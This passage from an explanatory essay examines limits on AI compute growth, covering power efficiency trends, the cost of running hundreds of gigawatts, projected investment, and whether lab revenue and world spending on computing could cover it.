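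Builders can also use less of the slow-growing input per unit of compute. If they need 30% less each year, 10% growth in supply supports 57% growth in compute. This is happening with power. Epoch AI finds that the single-site record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten, which implies about 40% more computing per watt each year. If every year's new chips improve at that rate, Patel's additions would still double the world's computing capacity in 2029, when power capacity grows by only 53%. Nothing similar has happened with electricians, and a gigawatt may need more lithography in 2030 than it does now.

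The buildout as a whole might become unaffordable even if no single input does. The first column of totals reaches 275 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost about $3.6 trillion a year to run at $13 million per megawatt-year. Patel thinks that once builders add 100 gigawatts a year, investment alone could reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion annually, and the upper figure is close to a tenth of today's world economy. Besiroglu expected in 2025 that compute could grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times before it took a sizable share of world output, so on that view the limit is still some way off.

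Revenue has to grow to match the cost. Patel thinks labs could earn $70–80 million per megawatt across all their compute by the end of 2027, up from about $20 million now, but only if they can keep releasing their best models. The history of computer spending is less encouraging. A bill of $3.6 trillion is roughly 3% of world output, about the share that American businesses now spend on all their computers. To pay it, the economy would have to roughly double the share of its income that it spends on computing, after 25 years in which that share fell.
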